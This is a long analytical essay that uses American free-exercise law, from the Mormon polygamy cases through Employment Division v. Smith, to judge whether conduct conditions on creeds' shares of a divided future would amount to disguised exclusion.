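# Free-exercise law as a guide to when conduct conditions on shares of the future exclude a creed

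## Conduct conditions on shares of the future, and why religious-freedom law bears on them

Some philosophers who write about the very long term have suggested that people with incompatible values could divide the future among themselves instead of fighting over it. Each community would get a share of the future, meaning the resources, territory or computing capacity assigned to it, and would use that share to live by its own creed. A creed here is any religion or other value system that its holders want to live by and spend their share on, so utilitarianism counts as well as Catholicism. The designers of such a division must decide how to treat creeds that nearly everyone else finds abhorrent. They can refuse those creeds a share, or they can attach a conduct condition to every share. A conduct condition is a rule about what holders may do, which they must obey to receive or keep their share.

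A conduct condition can exclude a creed without mentioning it. American courts have struggled from the beginning with laws that interfere with religious practice, and early state courts ruled both ways. The Supreme Court first took up the question in the polygamy cases, holding in *Reynolds v. United States* (1879) that religious duty did not excuse a Mormon from the law against polygamy. The Court was interpreting the Free Exercise Clause, the part of the First Amendment to the US Constitution that forbids laws prohibiting the free exercise of religion. Disagreements over that clause have since produced terms for distinguishing genuine rules of conduct from those designed to target a religion.

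### Trade between moral views

The case for dividing the future starts from a much smaller kind of bargain. *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) defines its title phrase as any trade that becomes possible because the parties hold different moral views. In the main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about animal suffering, while Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty and thinks animals have no moral standing. Victoria agrees to give 1 percent of her income to poverty relief if Paul stops eating meat. Both think the world is better as a result, though neither has persuaded the other. Such deals can work even between opponents. If two colleagues each plan to give $1,000 to rival sides of a gun-control fight, both would consider it better to send the $2,000 to a charity they both like.

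Ord formalizes the idea by giving every option a pair of numbers, (c₁, c₂), for how choiceworthy it is on the first party's moral view and on the second's. The default, (d₁, d₂), is the option that results if the two make no deal. A free trade needs an option with c₁ ≥ d₁ and c₂ ≥ d₂, with at least one strictly greater. If several options qualify, the outcome depends on how the parties bargain. The default matters a lot because each side judges an offer against what it would have had anyway.

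In August 2025, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill extended the argument to a cosmic scale in *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies how to navigate the arrival of advanced AI. They doubt that people will come to agree about ethics, even with superintelligent advisers, so they ask how much trade could achieve instead. In their example, most people hold fairly ordinary moral views and a smaller group holds total utilitarianism, the view that more happy lives are always better. The majority turns the Milky Way into its idea of utopia, and the utilitarians take all the other reachable galaxies.

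An invented example shows why both sides would sign. Suppose the two groups have equal claims on a thousand galaxies, the majority cares about almost nothing outside the Milky Way, and the utilitarians value every galaxy equally. If they split each galaxy in half, each group gets roughly half of what it wants. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the utilitarians take the other 999, the majority gets nearly everything it wants and the utilitarians get 99.9 percent of what they want.

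The gains from trade shrink when each side wants as much as possible of a different thing. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine Annie and Bob, who agree that worship matters enormously but disagree about which god to worship. No single activity serves both gods, so Annie and Bob have little to offer each other, and each might gain more by trading with an environmentalist. The same resources can sometimes serve two views (a society could be both very blissful and very wise), but they mostly cannot serve two exclusive creeds. A division appeals to such creeds because each gets a share of its own, so the terms attached to that share matter even more.

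### Uses of a share that others might forbid

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* concerns how agents with different values should treat one another. In one of the essays, *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), he tests tolerance by imagining a sect of kindly, law-abiding people who are odd only in wanting to spend their money making paperclips. On ordinary liberal principles, what they do in their own backyards is their business, as it is for a neighbour who collects stamps or is a Mormon. Carlsmith calls the wish to interfere a "meddling preference". He holds this view even though he thinks a universe made almost entirely of paperclips would be a catastrophic waste.

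Carlsmith's tolerance has limits, though. Nobody may torture a child, even in their own living room, and he would extend the same protection to digital minds that can suffer. He would not accommodate people who want to use their backyards as torture chambers or who insist on owning sentient, suffering slaves. He concedes that drawing these lines probably requires some specifically human values, and that liberalism is not a fully "neutral arbiter". That concession seems right, and it is a problem for anyone designing a division, because even the most defensible condition favors some values over others.

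Threats are another reason for rules. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, Alice can threaten to mistreat a great many of them unless Bob hands over resources. The Forethought essay includes a calculation of the possible damage. Suppose carried-out threats use up 1 percent of all resources, and bad things weigh a hundred times as much as good ones. The remaining 99 percent can yield at most 99 units of good against 100 units of bad, so the future is worse than nothing overall. Moorhouse and MacAskill also doubt that a legal system could easily separate such threats from other conduct. A community that mistreats animals because its creed requires it may look, from outside, exactly like one that does so to extort its neighbours.

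Outsiders' disapproval is the weakest ground for prohibiting a practice. Ord accepts that a moral trade can make the world worse in the view of people who took no part in it, though he expects the benefits to outweigh this if people of all views trade. Almost any use of a share can also make the world worse in some outsiders' view. If disapproval were enough to forbid a practice, only creeds that offended nobody would be safe, and there would be little left to divide. The presence of a victim inside the share is a much better reason for a prohibition, because the victim has not consented.

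### Exclusion in the form of a condition

Conduct conditions seem more generous to people with an abhorrent creed than excluding them outright. A believer who never acts on the worst part of the creed keeps a share, and the same rule applies to everyone. Carlsmith cites a fictional example from Eliezer Yudkowsky's story *Three Worlds Collide*, in which humans meet an alien species that eats its own conscious children. Rather than refuse the aliens any place at all, the humans look for a way to save the children while preserving as much of the aliens' culture as they can.

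But suppose a rule said that no holder may turn more than a thousandth of a share into wire goods. It would bind everybody, though only the paperclip sect would notice it. This is a disguised exclusion, meaning a conduct condition that shuts out a particular creed without naming it. Because the definition concerns effect, it also covers rules that most people would support, such as a ban on torture, which shuts out a creed devoted to torture. Whether a disguised exclusion is wrong therefore has to be judged by the harm the rule prevents, why the rule-makers chose it, or what they let other people do.

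This result can also come about without anyone intending it. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that under majority rule, people could ban things they value little but a minority values highly. Their present-day example is the criminal law on MDMA and psychedelic drugs. Such a majority may think a ban sacrifices very little, which would be true of its own losses but not of the minority's.

A condition can also remove a central part of a creed without reducing its membership. The Forethought essay notes that the Mormon Church gave up plural marriage in 1890, under heavy federal pressure, after its president reported a revelation, and that most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Counting who still held a share would not detect such a change. A community's acceptance of the terms may also show little about whether they are fair. In Ord's example, Paul can refuse Victoria's offer and keep eating meat.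 A community that must drop its central rite or receive no share is much worse off if it refuses, so it will agree to far more.

### What an American court does

Carlsmith includes a Mormon in his list of neighbours whom a liberal leaves alone. The National Constitution Center's *The Free Exercise Clause* reports that in nineteenth-century America the authorities jailed hundreds of Mormon church leaders and took the vote from ordinary members. The constitution already protected religious exercise at the time, which suggests that a general promise of tolerance does not by itself ensure that a religious group will be left alone.

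The First Amendment, ratified in December 1791, provides that "Congress shall make no law" establishing a religion "or prohibiting the free exercise thereof" (Historical Society of the New York Courts, *Amendment I of the United States Constitution*). The word "exercise" plainly covers actions as well as beliefs, according to the National Constitution Center. The clause mentions only Congress, but the Supreme Court has applied it to the states since 1940, and cities must obey it too.

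A court reviews a law only when someone the law affects sues or raises the Constitution as a defence to a charge. The judges then choose a standard of review, which sets how strong a justification the government must have, and decide whether its justification is strong enough. If it is not, they strike the law down or refuse to enforce it against that person. Much of the argument is over which standard applies, because that choice often decides the case.

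The lenient standard is rational basis review, under which a law passes if it is reasonably related to a legitimate aim. The Montana Legislature's *Standard of Review* reduces this to whether the law has "any possible purpose", and nearly every law has one.

Under strict scrutiny, the government has to show that a law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, so a law that restricts much more than its aim requires fails even if the aim is important. In *Mahmoud v. Taylor*, a 2025 case about storybooks in public schools, Justice Samuel Alito wrote of "interests of the highest order", as SCOTUSblog reported. Governments usually lose under this test, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Strict Scrutiny*, but religious claimants have won less often than that suggests. From the 1960s until 1990, the Supreme Court was supposed to demand a compelling interest whenever a law burdened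 religious practice, yet the National Constitution Center notes that it turned down more requests for exemptions than it granted. The justices sometimes found the government's interest compelling and sometimes found no legally recognised burden.

Since *Employment Division v. Smith* in 1990, strict scrutiny has been the exception. The government may generally impose incidental burdens on religion, meaning burdens that are a side effect of a law rather than its object, if the law is neutral and generally applicable. A law that fails either requirement faces strict scrutiny, as the Congressional Research Service's *Free Exercise of Religion at School* explains. This may change soon. A ruling for the Catholic preschools in *St. Mary Parish v. Roy*, now before the Supreme Court, might require the justices to dismantle *Smith*, according to a CNN analysis summarised in Raw Story's *'What are we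 waiting for?'* (2026). The distinctions in the cases would remain useful to someone drafting conditions on shares even if the Court stopped attaching the same consequences to them.

Ord, Moorhouse and MacAskill, and Carlsmith do not apply free-exercise doctrine to the division of the future in the works discussed here. Applying it there is an inference from the cases, and it has obvious weak points, starting with the fact that no constitution or court governs galaxies. The comparison is still worth trying because in both settings people with power have promised not to exclude a creed but have kept the right to regulate conduct, and they can use that right to get around the promise.

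### Four ways a rule can bear on a creed

The cases make more sense with four situations kept apart.

- The rule names the creed. During the campaign against polygamy, Congress dissolved the Mormon Church by name and took most of its property.
- Lawmakers aim the rule at the creed in neutral words. The city of Hialeah, Florida, banned the "unnecessary" killing of animals in a "ritual or ceremony", and drew the ban so that it reached only a small, unpopular religion that practises animal sacrifice.
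- The rule burdens the creed as a side effect. A general ban on peyote, a hallucinogenic drug, also stops members of the Native American Church from taking it as a sacrament.
- The rule burdens everyone alike. A sales tax takes the same percentage of the price of a Bible as of a cookbook.

Under current law, a rule that names or targets a creed faces strict scrutiny, while a rule that burdens the creed only as a side effect, or along with others, ordinarily does not. A rule's wording reliably shows only whether it names a creed. Two cities could pass the same ban on killing animals at home, one because of a disease outbreak and the other to drive out a congregation, and a reader could not tell from the texts which was which. Either ban would stop the congregation from performing its sacrifices. Whether the law should treat the two bans differently therefore depends on whether a rule's purpose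 should count, or only its effect on the people under it.

The line between a side effect and a shared burden is also hard to draw. A total ban on alcohol applies to every drinker, but most drinkers lose a pleasure while a Catholic priest loses a sacrament. The ban treats everyone alike if we compare what people may do, but not if we compare what they lose. The peyote ban raises the same problem, and so would a ban on psychedelics across every share of the future.

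The polygamy laws are hard to classify. The ban in *Reynolds* applied to anyone, of any religion, who married while already married, so on its face it burdened the Mormons only as a side effect. Yet the National Constitution Center describes the laws of that period as aimed at suppressing polygamy among the Mormons, which would put them in the same category as Hialeah's.

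## Belief and conduct: the polygamy cases

The polygamy laws reached the Supreme Court through a case that both sides helped arrange. Congress made bigamy a crime in the federal territories in 1862, but for over a decade nobody enforced the law in Utah, where most people were Mormons. By 1874 federal officials wanted a conviction, and Mormon leaders wanted a ruling that the law was unconstitutional. In *Natural Law and the Rhetoric of Empire*, Oman (2011) recounts the bargain they struck. The church supplied a defendant, an English convert named George Reynolds who had recently taken a second wife, and gave the prosecutors a list of witnesses. Some Mormons later said the officials had also promised not to punish him, but he was punished.

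Cooperation soon ended. Utah's territorial supreme court threw out the first conviction because of a fault in the grand jury. At the second trial, officers could not find Reynolds's second wife, Amelia Jane Schofield, so the judge admitted the testimony she had given at the first. The jury convicted Reynolds again, and the judge sentenced him to two years in prison and a $500 fine.

Nobody in *Reynolds v. United States* disputed what Reynolds's creed required. According to Chief Justice Waite, Reynolds had proved that his church taught men to practise polygamy when circumstances allowed, traced this duty to a revelation from God, and held that the penalty for refusing was "damnation in the life to come". Church authorities had given Reynolds permission to marry again, and one of them had performed the ceremony. Reynolds asked the trial judge to tell the jurors that they must acquit him if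 he had married out of what he believed to be a religious duty. The judge refused, and told them that a man who deliberately married a second time legally had criminal intent, even if he thought himself inspired.

The lawyers gave religious freedom little attention. Magrath (1965), in *Chief Justice Waite and the "Twin Relic"*, finds that the 63-page brief for Reynolds has little more than five pages on it and never mentions the First Amendment. The justices first voted only five to four to uphold the conviction, with Waite among the four, though Magrath thinks their doubts concerned the conduct of the trial. In the end, no justice dissented on the religious question.

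### Waite's argument

Waite's reasoning on religion runs in six steps.

1. The First Amendment took away all of Congress's power over opinion, but left it free to reach actions that violate social duties or undermine good order. Waite drew this from Thomas Jefferson, who had written that government's powers reach "actions only, and not opinions".
2. Polygamy is an action of that kind. England had punished it for centuries, at one time with death, and every American state had always treated it as an offence. Virginia re-enacted the death penalty for it in 1788, soon after passing Jefferson's statute on religious freedom.
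3. Society is built on marriage, and the form of marriage shapes the form of government. Polygamy leads large communities into despotism.
4. Congress may therefore forbid polygamy in the territories.
5. If believers were exempt, one man would go to prison and another go free for the same act. Each citizen could "become a law unto himself", and government would exist only in name.
6. Reynolds's belief was therefore no defence.

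The first step is ambiguous. If Congress may regulate any action, steps two and three are unnecessary, because a ban on baptism would be as valid as a ban on bigamy. If it may regulate only actions that damage good order, a court has to decide from the evidence whether polygamy does so. Waite wrote as if the second reading were correct, but the rule that people took from his opinion, that belief is free and conduct is not, fits the first.

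Oman describes the underlying difficulty as finding a baseline. The free-exercise guarantee would not restrain legislatures if they could end a practice's protection by making it a crime, but if any religious claim could defeat any criminal law, people could exempt themselves from whatever laws their consciences rejected. Deciding which prohibitions believers must obey therefore requires a standard outside both the statute and the creed.

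Step five is weaker than it sounds, because legislatures often write exceptions into criminal laws and government continues to function. Waite's fear makes more sense if the believer alone decides when the exception applies, since he then chooses his own law. It has much less force against an exception whose limits a court defines.

### Human sacrifice and widow-burning

To support his argument, Waite said that a government could stop a human sacrifice even if the killer thought it a necessary part of worship, and could stop a widow from burning herself on her husband's funeral pyre even if she thought it her duty.

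Waite's first comparison, to human sacrifice, refutes the claim that a sincere religious duty excuses every crime, but Reynolds's side had never claimed that. It doesn't show that such a duty can never excuse a crime. Human sacrifice also kills someone, usually against their will, and Waite pointed to nobody in Reynolds's household who had suffered comparable harm.

Widow-burning is a better comparison, because the widow was, at least in theory, willing. If a government may stop her anyway, consent does not always protect a practice from the law. But death is irreversible, and a widow whose family expects her to burn may not be choosing freely. To extend the point to plural marriage, Waite needed to show either that it gravely harmed willing adults or that the wives were not really willing, and he showed neither.

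The history behind the comparison also counts against it. American opponents of polygamy took British rule in India as their model and praised it for suppressing widow-burning, but the British left Indian polygamy alone. Oman found two politicians who pointed this out. James Blair, a Missouri congressman, cited British tolerance when he tried to repeal the bigamy law in 1872, and Senator Brown of Georgia raised it again ten years later. Brown thought the British tolerated polygamy because they dared not do otherwise, so they may have acted more from prudence than from principle, but they still found that they could tolerate it.

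The opinion also discusses a third case that gets less attention, *Regina v. Wagstaff*, in which an English court held that parents were not guilty of manslaughter when they relied on their faith to cure a sick child and called no doctor. Waite distinguished the parents' omission from Reynolds's "positive act". Under that distinction, a creed that forbids medicine can excuse parents whose untreated child dies, but a creed that commands a second marriage cannot excuse bigamy. Applied to shares of the future, the distinction would oddly favor a community whose creed forbids acts over one whose creed requires them, even if both did equal harm.

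### The rule that Reynolds's lawyers proposed

Oman reconstructs a more careful theory from the brief, reports of the oral argument and a pamphlet by George Q. Cannon, the church leader who had directed the litigation. The lawyers distinguished acts that are wrong in themselves, such as murder, from acts that are wrong only because a legislature has forbidden them. Believers would have to obey laws against the first kind but could claim First Amendment protection for the second.

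The lawyers used two tests from an older tradition of natural law to tell the kinds apart. One was scripture. The Ten Commandments do not forbid polygamy, and the Hebrew patriarchs practised it. The other was the agreement of nations. All legal systems forbid murder, but many permit a man several wives. Cannon accepted that deserting a wife and secretly marrying another woman was a serious wrong everywhere, but said plural marriage involved neither desertion nor deceit.

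Waite never discussed this theory, which answers the charge that Reynolds wanted every citizen to be a law unto himself. But it has a serious flaw: a test that protects whatever is not universally condemned could protect widow-burning and human sacrifice, which some societies have accepted. Slavery would have passed the test for most of history. The distinction is attractive because murder and torture injure someone, and a theory based directly on injury would not depend on how many nations condemn an act. Appealing to scripture would not help divide the future among creeds that share no scripture.

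### When the practice is the creed

The most common objection to *Reynolds* is that freedom of belief is worth little to someone who believes he must act. Reynolds could believe that God would damn him for obeying the law, but he still had to obey it. Magrath calls the distinction between opinion and action a weak analysis, because nearly all serious religion involves doing something, whether holding ceremonies, handing out tracts or running schools. A government that could regulate all of these activities might strip a religion of its content without restricting any opinion.

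Magrath nevertheless defends the result. As he reads Waite, the government may restrict religious action only through general laws that do not single out a church, and without such a rule there would be chaos. All criminal law enforces somebody's moral judgment, so a believer who objects to a bigamy law has no better claim than one who objects to taxes. The Supreme Court relied on *Reynolds* for a similar point in *Employment Division v. Smith*.

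But this defence needs the bigamy law to have been general, and Magrath concedes in a footnote that Congress aimed it at Mormon polygamy. He replies that it also expressed what most Americans had long believed about marriage. That is true, but a majority that targets a minority is usually acting on something it has long believed. (Whether the law would pass the modern test for targeting is a separate matter.)

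His other reply is that a court that excuses people for acting on their faith must find out whether they are sincere, and perhaps how much the practice matters to their religion. In *People v. Woody* (1964), the California Supreme Court overturned the convictions of three Navajo men for using peyote because the drug was at the "theological heart" of their religion. The court distinguished *Reynolds* partly because it considered polygamy not essential to Mormon practice. Magrath objects that this is true only if religion means physical ceremonies.

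The Mormon church taught plural marriage as a duty, yet Magrath reports an estimate that only about 8 percent of Mormon men had more than one wife. An outsider could reasonably conclude from a count of households that the practice was marginal, or from the doctrine that it was central. Anyone who drafts conduct conditions for shares of the future would have similar trouble deciding which practices a creed could give up and remain the same creed.

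### How much harm had anyone shown?

Waite's history of bigamy laws shows that people had long disapproved of polygamy, but not how it affected anyone. For its effects, he relied on Francis Lieber, a German American political philosopher who had written that polygamy leads to "stationary despotism". Waite cited no testimony about Mormon families, and he even allowed that a colony of polygamists might exist for a time without appearing to disturb its neighbours.

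Waite also wrote that polygamy had always been "odious" to the northern and western nations of Europe and was almost entirely a feature of Asian and African life. John-Charles Duffy's annotated edition of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Reynolds v. United States* prints the passage from Lieber that Waite was paraphrasing. Lieber made the remark about polygamy while explaining why he considered the white race politically superior to all others.

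Oman argues that this language mattered to the Court's reasoning. Writers of the period described Mormons, most of them from New England or northern Europe, as a foreign race. An army surgeon reported that polygamy had already given them yellow, sunken faces and feeble sons. Schuyler Colfax, vice president under Ulysses Grant, had compared federal action in Utah with British rule in India, and the judge at Reynolds's second trial made the same comparison to the jury. On Oman's account, Waite cast Congress as a civilizing empire and used against Reynolds the foreign customs that his lawyers had cited to show what human reason permits. Part of this is inference, since Waite never mentioned British India by name. But the widow on the pyre was a stock image in attacks on the Mormons, and Waite's readers would have recognized it.

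A prejudiced argument can still have a true conclusion. Many opponents of polygamy cared about the wives, and *The Mormon Question* (Gordon 2001) describes their claim that it was a new form of slavery for white women. The church's own defence of the practice told a wife to be subject to her husband "in all things". Mormons could point in reply to women who had left. Ann Eliza Young, a former wife of Brigham Young, gave nearly 2,000 lectures against polygamy and sometimes earned $20,000 a year. Her career proves that a wife could leave, but not that leaving was easy for a woman without an audience.

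Women's suffrage in Utah offered a better test. In 1869 George Julian, an Indiana congressman, proposed giving Utah's women the vote so that they could help end polygamy. Utah's own legislature then enfranchised them, and *The Legislative Antipolygamy Campaign*, an article in BYU Studies, says this brought the church's party more votes. Perhaps the women supported plural marriage, or perhaps, as Magrath believes, they voted as the church told them to. Congress took the vote away from all of them in 1887, with that question unresolved.

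### From a forbidden act to forbidden believers

The Morrill Act of 1862 punished only the act of marrying while a husband or wife was still alive, with a maximum penalty of five years in prison and a $500 fine. Justin Morrill, the Vermont congressman it was named after, had assured the House in 1856 that he had no wish to interfere with religious freedom. Even so, his act also annulled territorial laws that supported polygamy and limited the real estate that a religious body could hold in a territory to $50,000.

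The ban on polygamy failed as a rule of conduct. Prosecutors had to prove a wedding, and Mormons did not keep public records of plural ones. Driggs, in *The Prosecutions Begin*, calls such proof almost impossible to get. Local juries also would not convict, so Congress moved important cases to federal courts in 1874. After *Reynolds*, the church told its members to resist. Wilford Woodruff, one of its apostles, announced in 1879 that he would rather go to prison and to death than desert his wives and children.

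The government was frustrated by the church's political power as well as by plural marriage. Mormon leaders controlled Utah's legislature and local courts, and until 1870 the church had its own army of 13,000 men. Election officials marked ballots with the voter's registration number, which let the hierarchy see how members voted. President Rutherford Hayes wrote in his diary that Mormonism was nothing as a religious idea but an enemy as "a system of government". The church's political power is the best argument for what followed. A community that controls its own police, juries and elections can promise to obey a conduct condition and then not enforce it, and designers of a divided future would have to plan for that.

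Congress responded with the Edmunds Act of 1882, which created a new offence for men who cohabited with more than one woman. The offence carried up to six months in prison, and prosecutors did not have to prove a wedding. The act also excluded people from juries in these cases merely for believing in polygamy. It barred polygamists and their wives from voting, even if no court had convicted them. A commission of five presidential appointees took over Utah's elections and kept an estimated 12,000 people from the polls. Senator Augustus Garland of Arkansas spoke in favour of the bill. Years earlier, as Oman notes, he had gone to the Supreme Court to overturn an oath that kept former Confederates like him from practising law.

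The case of Angus Cannon, a church leader in Salt Lake City, shows what the new offence covered. Cannon shared a large house with three wives, each in her own apartment, and ate with each about a third of the time. His lawyer offered to prove that Cannon had told his family he would obey the 1882 act by ending sexual relations with his wives while continuing to support them. The judge refused to hear this evidence and told the jurors to convict if Cannon had lived in the same house with two of the women, eaten at their tables and presented them to the world as his wives. They convicted him, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict in 1885.

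Cannon was not perfectly obedient, since Driggs records that he had married a fourth wife only months before his arrest. The legal rule is still remarkable. Mormons complained that it punished a man for openly supporting his wives, while a non-Mormon who kept a mistress in a separate house had nothing to fear. Magrath answers, probably rightly, that requiring proof of sex would have sent federal officers into bedrooms. Yet if a law punishes acknowledged marriages and overlooks secret affairs, its application depends on what the partners claim their relationship to be, and that claim was the religious part. Historians commonly put the number of men imprisoned under these laws at about 1,300.

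Idaho's territorial legislature went further with an election law, quoted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Davis v. Beason*, that disqualified bigamists, anyone who encouraged others to become bigamists, and any member of an organization that did so. To be able to vote, Samuel Davis, a Mormon, swore that he belonged to no such organization. Gillman, Graber and Whittington report in their collection of excerpts with commentary, also titled *Davis v. Beason*, that a court fined him and ordered him to spend 250 days in prison.

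The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against Davis in February 1890. Justice Field, in *Davis v. Beason*, reasoned that polygamy was a crime in all "civilized and Christian countries", that religion meant a person's views about his Creator, and that calling the encouragement of a crime a tenet did not make it religion. He imagined sects that practised human sacrifice or promiscuous sex, and said that the law would swiftly punish them for carrying out their doctrines. His examples concern people who act, but Idaho had excluded people who had married once, or never, because of their church membership. Eleven years earlier, the Court had held that government may regulate conduct but not belief. It now approved a penalty for membership, and Field treated this ruling as if it followed from the earlier one.

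Three months later the Court dealt with the church itself. The Edmunds–Tucker Act of 1887 had dissolved it and left it only places of worship, parsonages and burial grounds. In *The Late Corporation of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-Day Saints*, Justice Bradley upheld the seizure of the rest of its property. He relied on the law of charities, under which a government may redirect a charity's funds to a similar lawful purpose if the charity's own purpose is unlawful. He suggested schools for Utah. He dismissed the claim of religious freedom as "a sophistical plea" and compared the Mormons with the Thugs of India, who had supposedly thought assassination a religious duty. Three justices dissented.

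Bradley argued that the money was connected to the crime, since the church used its funds to spread polygamy. But the same funds supported everything else the church did, and most of its members were not polygamists. MTSU's entry *Late Corporation of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints* describes the 1887 act as a law now considered to violate the First Amendment.

### Bans on conduct and bans on membership

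Each step from 1862 to 1890 had a practical reason. Weddings were hard to prove, so Congress punished shared households. Jurors sympathized with defendants, so Congress removed believers from juries. Voters kept electing the church's allies, so Congress took away their votes. Anyone who enforces a conduct condition against a determined community will likewise be tempted to penalize membership instead, because it is much easier to prove than conduct.

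A Mormon with one wife could comply with the Morrill Act without changing anything, but under Idaho's law he could vote only if he left his church. If he stayed, he could not try to change the law in the ordinary way, by voting for legislators who might repeal it. After statehood, Idaho adopted an oath under which even leaving the church no longer restored the vote. *Unconstitutional*, a newspaper report from the period, says that voters had to swear they had not belonged to an organization teaching polygamy since 1 January 1888, although the church had by then renounced the practice. A district judge struck down the oath.

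The Supreme Court rejected much of *Davis* in *Romer v. Evans* (1996), a case about a Colorado measure that denied gay people legal protection from discrimination. The Court said *Davis* is "no longer good law" to the extent that it allowed a state to deny the vote to people who advocate a practice. It added that a voting ban based on a group's status would have to survive strict scrutiny, and was very unlikely to do so. It left alone the rule that states may deny the vote to convicted felons.

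*Romer* therefore separates three grounds that Field had treated as one: what people have done, what they advocate and which group they belong to. A drafter could use the same distinction to check a condition on shares of the future, although no court has extended the case this way. If the condition would take a share from someone who accepts the whole creed but never performs the forbidden act, it is not a conduct condition, even if it is labeled as one.

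### Statehood on a condition

Utah asked to become a state six times between 1859 and 1887, and Congress refused each time. Woodruff had said in 1879 that he preferred prison and death to obeying the marriage laws, but in 1890, by then the church's president, he issued the Manifesto, in which he agreed to obey them. The New-York Historical Society attributes the decision to his fear that continuing to defend plural marriage would destroy the church.

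In October 1893 Congress settled the uses of the seized property, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Mormon Church* records, and in July 1894 it passed an Enabling Act that offered Utah statehood on conditions. The act required Utah's constitution to guarantee "perfect toleration of religious sentiment", provided that plural marriages were "forever prohibited". Utah could not withdraw the provision without the consent of the United States. Utah accepted these terms and became a state in January 1896.

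This is the closest case in American history to a community receiving a share on a condition about conduct. It is encouraging in some ways. The terms were mild compared with Idaho's oath, since they restricted a practice but not doctrine, and a Mormon who still thought plural marriage holy could vote, preach and hold office. The church survived and prospered.

The way Congress obtained these terms was objectionable. It had spent years worsening Utah's default, in Ord's sense of what happens without an agreement. By 1890 that default was more prison, more confiscation and no vote, and almost any terms would have looked like a gain by comparison.

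The rule of 1894 also split the believers. Most could meet its condition, but it excluded the fundamentalists, who thought that no president of the church could repeal a commandment and broke away. Editors' notes to an edition of *Davis v. Beason* put membership in such fundamentalist groups at about 50,000 and mention a Utah man with ten wives who received a five-year sentence in 2001.

### A later test of the harm claim

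In 2010, the Supreme Court of British Columbia became the first court to examine, in something like a full trial, the evidence that polygamy is harmful. The province had tried to prosecute two leaders of Bountiful, a fundamentalist Mormon settlement, but the case collapsed over the appointment of the prosecutor. The government then asked the court directly whether Canada's ban on polygamy was constitutional, and the court appointed a lawyer to argue that it was not.

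Chief Justice Robert Bauman heard 42 days of evidence and argument. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich testified that when some men marry several women, others find no wife, and that communities with many unmarried young men tend to have more crime. The political scientist Rose McDermott presented statistics from many countries that linked polygamy to worse outcomes for women and children. On the other side, Angela Campbell, a law professor who had interviewed women in Bountiful, reported that many described their marriages as their own choice. Women from the settlement also testified anonymously.

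In his November 2011 judgment, Bauman found that women in polygamous marriages face higher rates of domestic violence and depression, that their children die more often in infancy and do worse at school, and that the practice creates pressure to marry girls young and to drive boys out. He concluded that these harms occur wherever polygamy exists and are not peculiar to one religion. He held that the ban infringed the religious freedom of fundamentalist Mormons but that preventing these harms justified the infringement. He exempted minors who marry into polygamy from prosecution. A court convicted the two leaders in 2017.

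Bauman's method was better than the one used in *Reynolds*. He admitted that the law restricted religion, so he had to ask whether the government had a good enough reason, and he let opponents challenge the evidence. That evidence still has limits, because countries where polygamy is common differ from others in wealth, law and much else, which makes the effect of polygamy hard to isolate statistically. Some of the trouble in places like Bountiful may also come from their isolation, to which a criminal ban contributes.

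Utah's legislators acted on that last possibility in 2020. They reduced bigamy among consenting adults from a felony, with up to five years in prison, to an infraction, comparable to a traffic offence. It remains a felony when it involves fraud, threats or coercion. Supporters of the change said that fear of prosecution had kept victims in polygamous communities from reporting abuse. Concern for women and children thus led Utah to stop jailing people for the marriages themselves, although the same concern had led a Canadian judge to uphold a criminal ban. The legislators could not make plural marriage lawful, because the state's constitution still contains the promise that Congress required in 1894.

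## The rule of Employment Division v. Smith

Almost two centuries before *Reynolds*, the English philosopher John Locke, in *A Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689), imagined a congregation that wanted to sacrifice a calf. He thought no law should stop it. The calf's owner may kill it at home and burn any part he likes, since this injures nobody and damages nobody else's property, so he may do the same in a religious meeting. But if disease had wiped out much of the country's cattle, the government could forbid everyone to kill calves for any purpose until the herds recovered. Locke thought such a law would prohibit slaughter, not sacrifice. He applied the same distinction to laws that require conduct. A government that believed washing protected infants from disease could order parents to wash them, but it could not order baptisms.

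Locke did not think a sincere believer could claim a religious exemption, meaning permission to do what a law forbids everyone else to do because one's religion requires it. He thought someone whose conscience condemns a law made for the public good should refuse to do what he thinks wrong and accept the punishment. Locke also held that a government may act only to protect life, property and the common good, and must not oppress a church "under pretence of public good". But if ruler and subjects disagree about whether a law serves the public, he writes, only God can judge between them. In the United States, judges decide such disputes, and in Employment Division v. Smith (1990) five of the nine justices tried to limit how many they would have to decide.

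### Two drug counsellors

The Supreme Court's *Employment Division v. Smith* (1990) began as a dispute about unemployment benefits. Alfred Smith and Galen Black worked for a private drug-rehabilitation organization and belonged to the Native American Church, whose members believe the peyote plant embodies their deity and eating it is an act of worship. Their employer fired them for taking peyote at a church ceremony. Oregon refused them benefits because they had lost their jobs through "misconduct".

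Oregon's supreme court sided with the two men. It reasoned that the misconduct rule existed to protect the benefit fund's finances, which was too weak a reason to burden their religion, and that the legality of peyote did not matter. The US Supreme Court disagreed in 1988. It held that if a state may make an act a crime, it may also take the smaller step of refusing benefits to people who commit it. The justices sent the case back for the Oregon court to decide whether the state's drug law covered sacramental use. The Oregon court held that it did, but that the ban violated the Free Exercise Clause.

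The case therefore became a test of a criminal law that Oregon had never tried to enforce against either man. Justice Harry Blackmun found only one reported Oregon prosecution for religious peyote use, from 1975.

In April 1990 Oregon won by six votes to three. Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion, which set the rule, had a bare majority of five. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor agreed that Oregon should win but rejected the rule. Blackmun dissented, joined by two other justices.

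### What the rule forbids

Under *Smith*, people must obey a "valid and neutral law of general applicability" even if obeying it would violate their religion. Courts consider a law neutral if its object is not to restrict a practice because of the practice's religious motive. They consider it generally applicable if it covers all conduct that threatens its aim, not only religious conduct. The government does not have to show a compelling interest when a burden on religion is "merely the incidental effect" of such a law.

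Religious belief remains fully protected under Smith. Scalia wrote that a government may not punish doctrines it thinks false or impose special disabilities on people because of their religious views or status, which would rule out Idaho's old voting law. A state also may not ban an act of worship only when people do it for religious reasons, or only because of the belief it displays. His examples were bans on casting statues for worship and on bowing down before a golden calf. He admitted that no such law had ever come before the Court.

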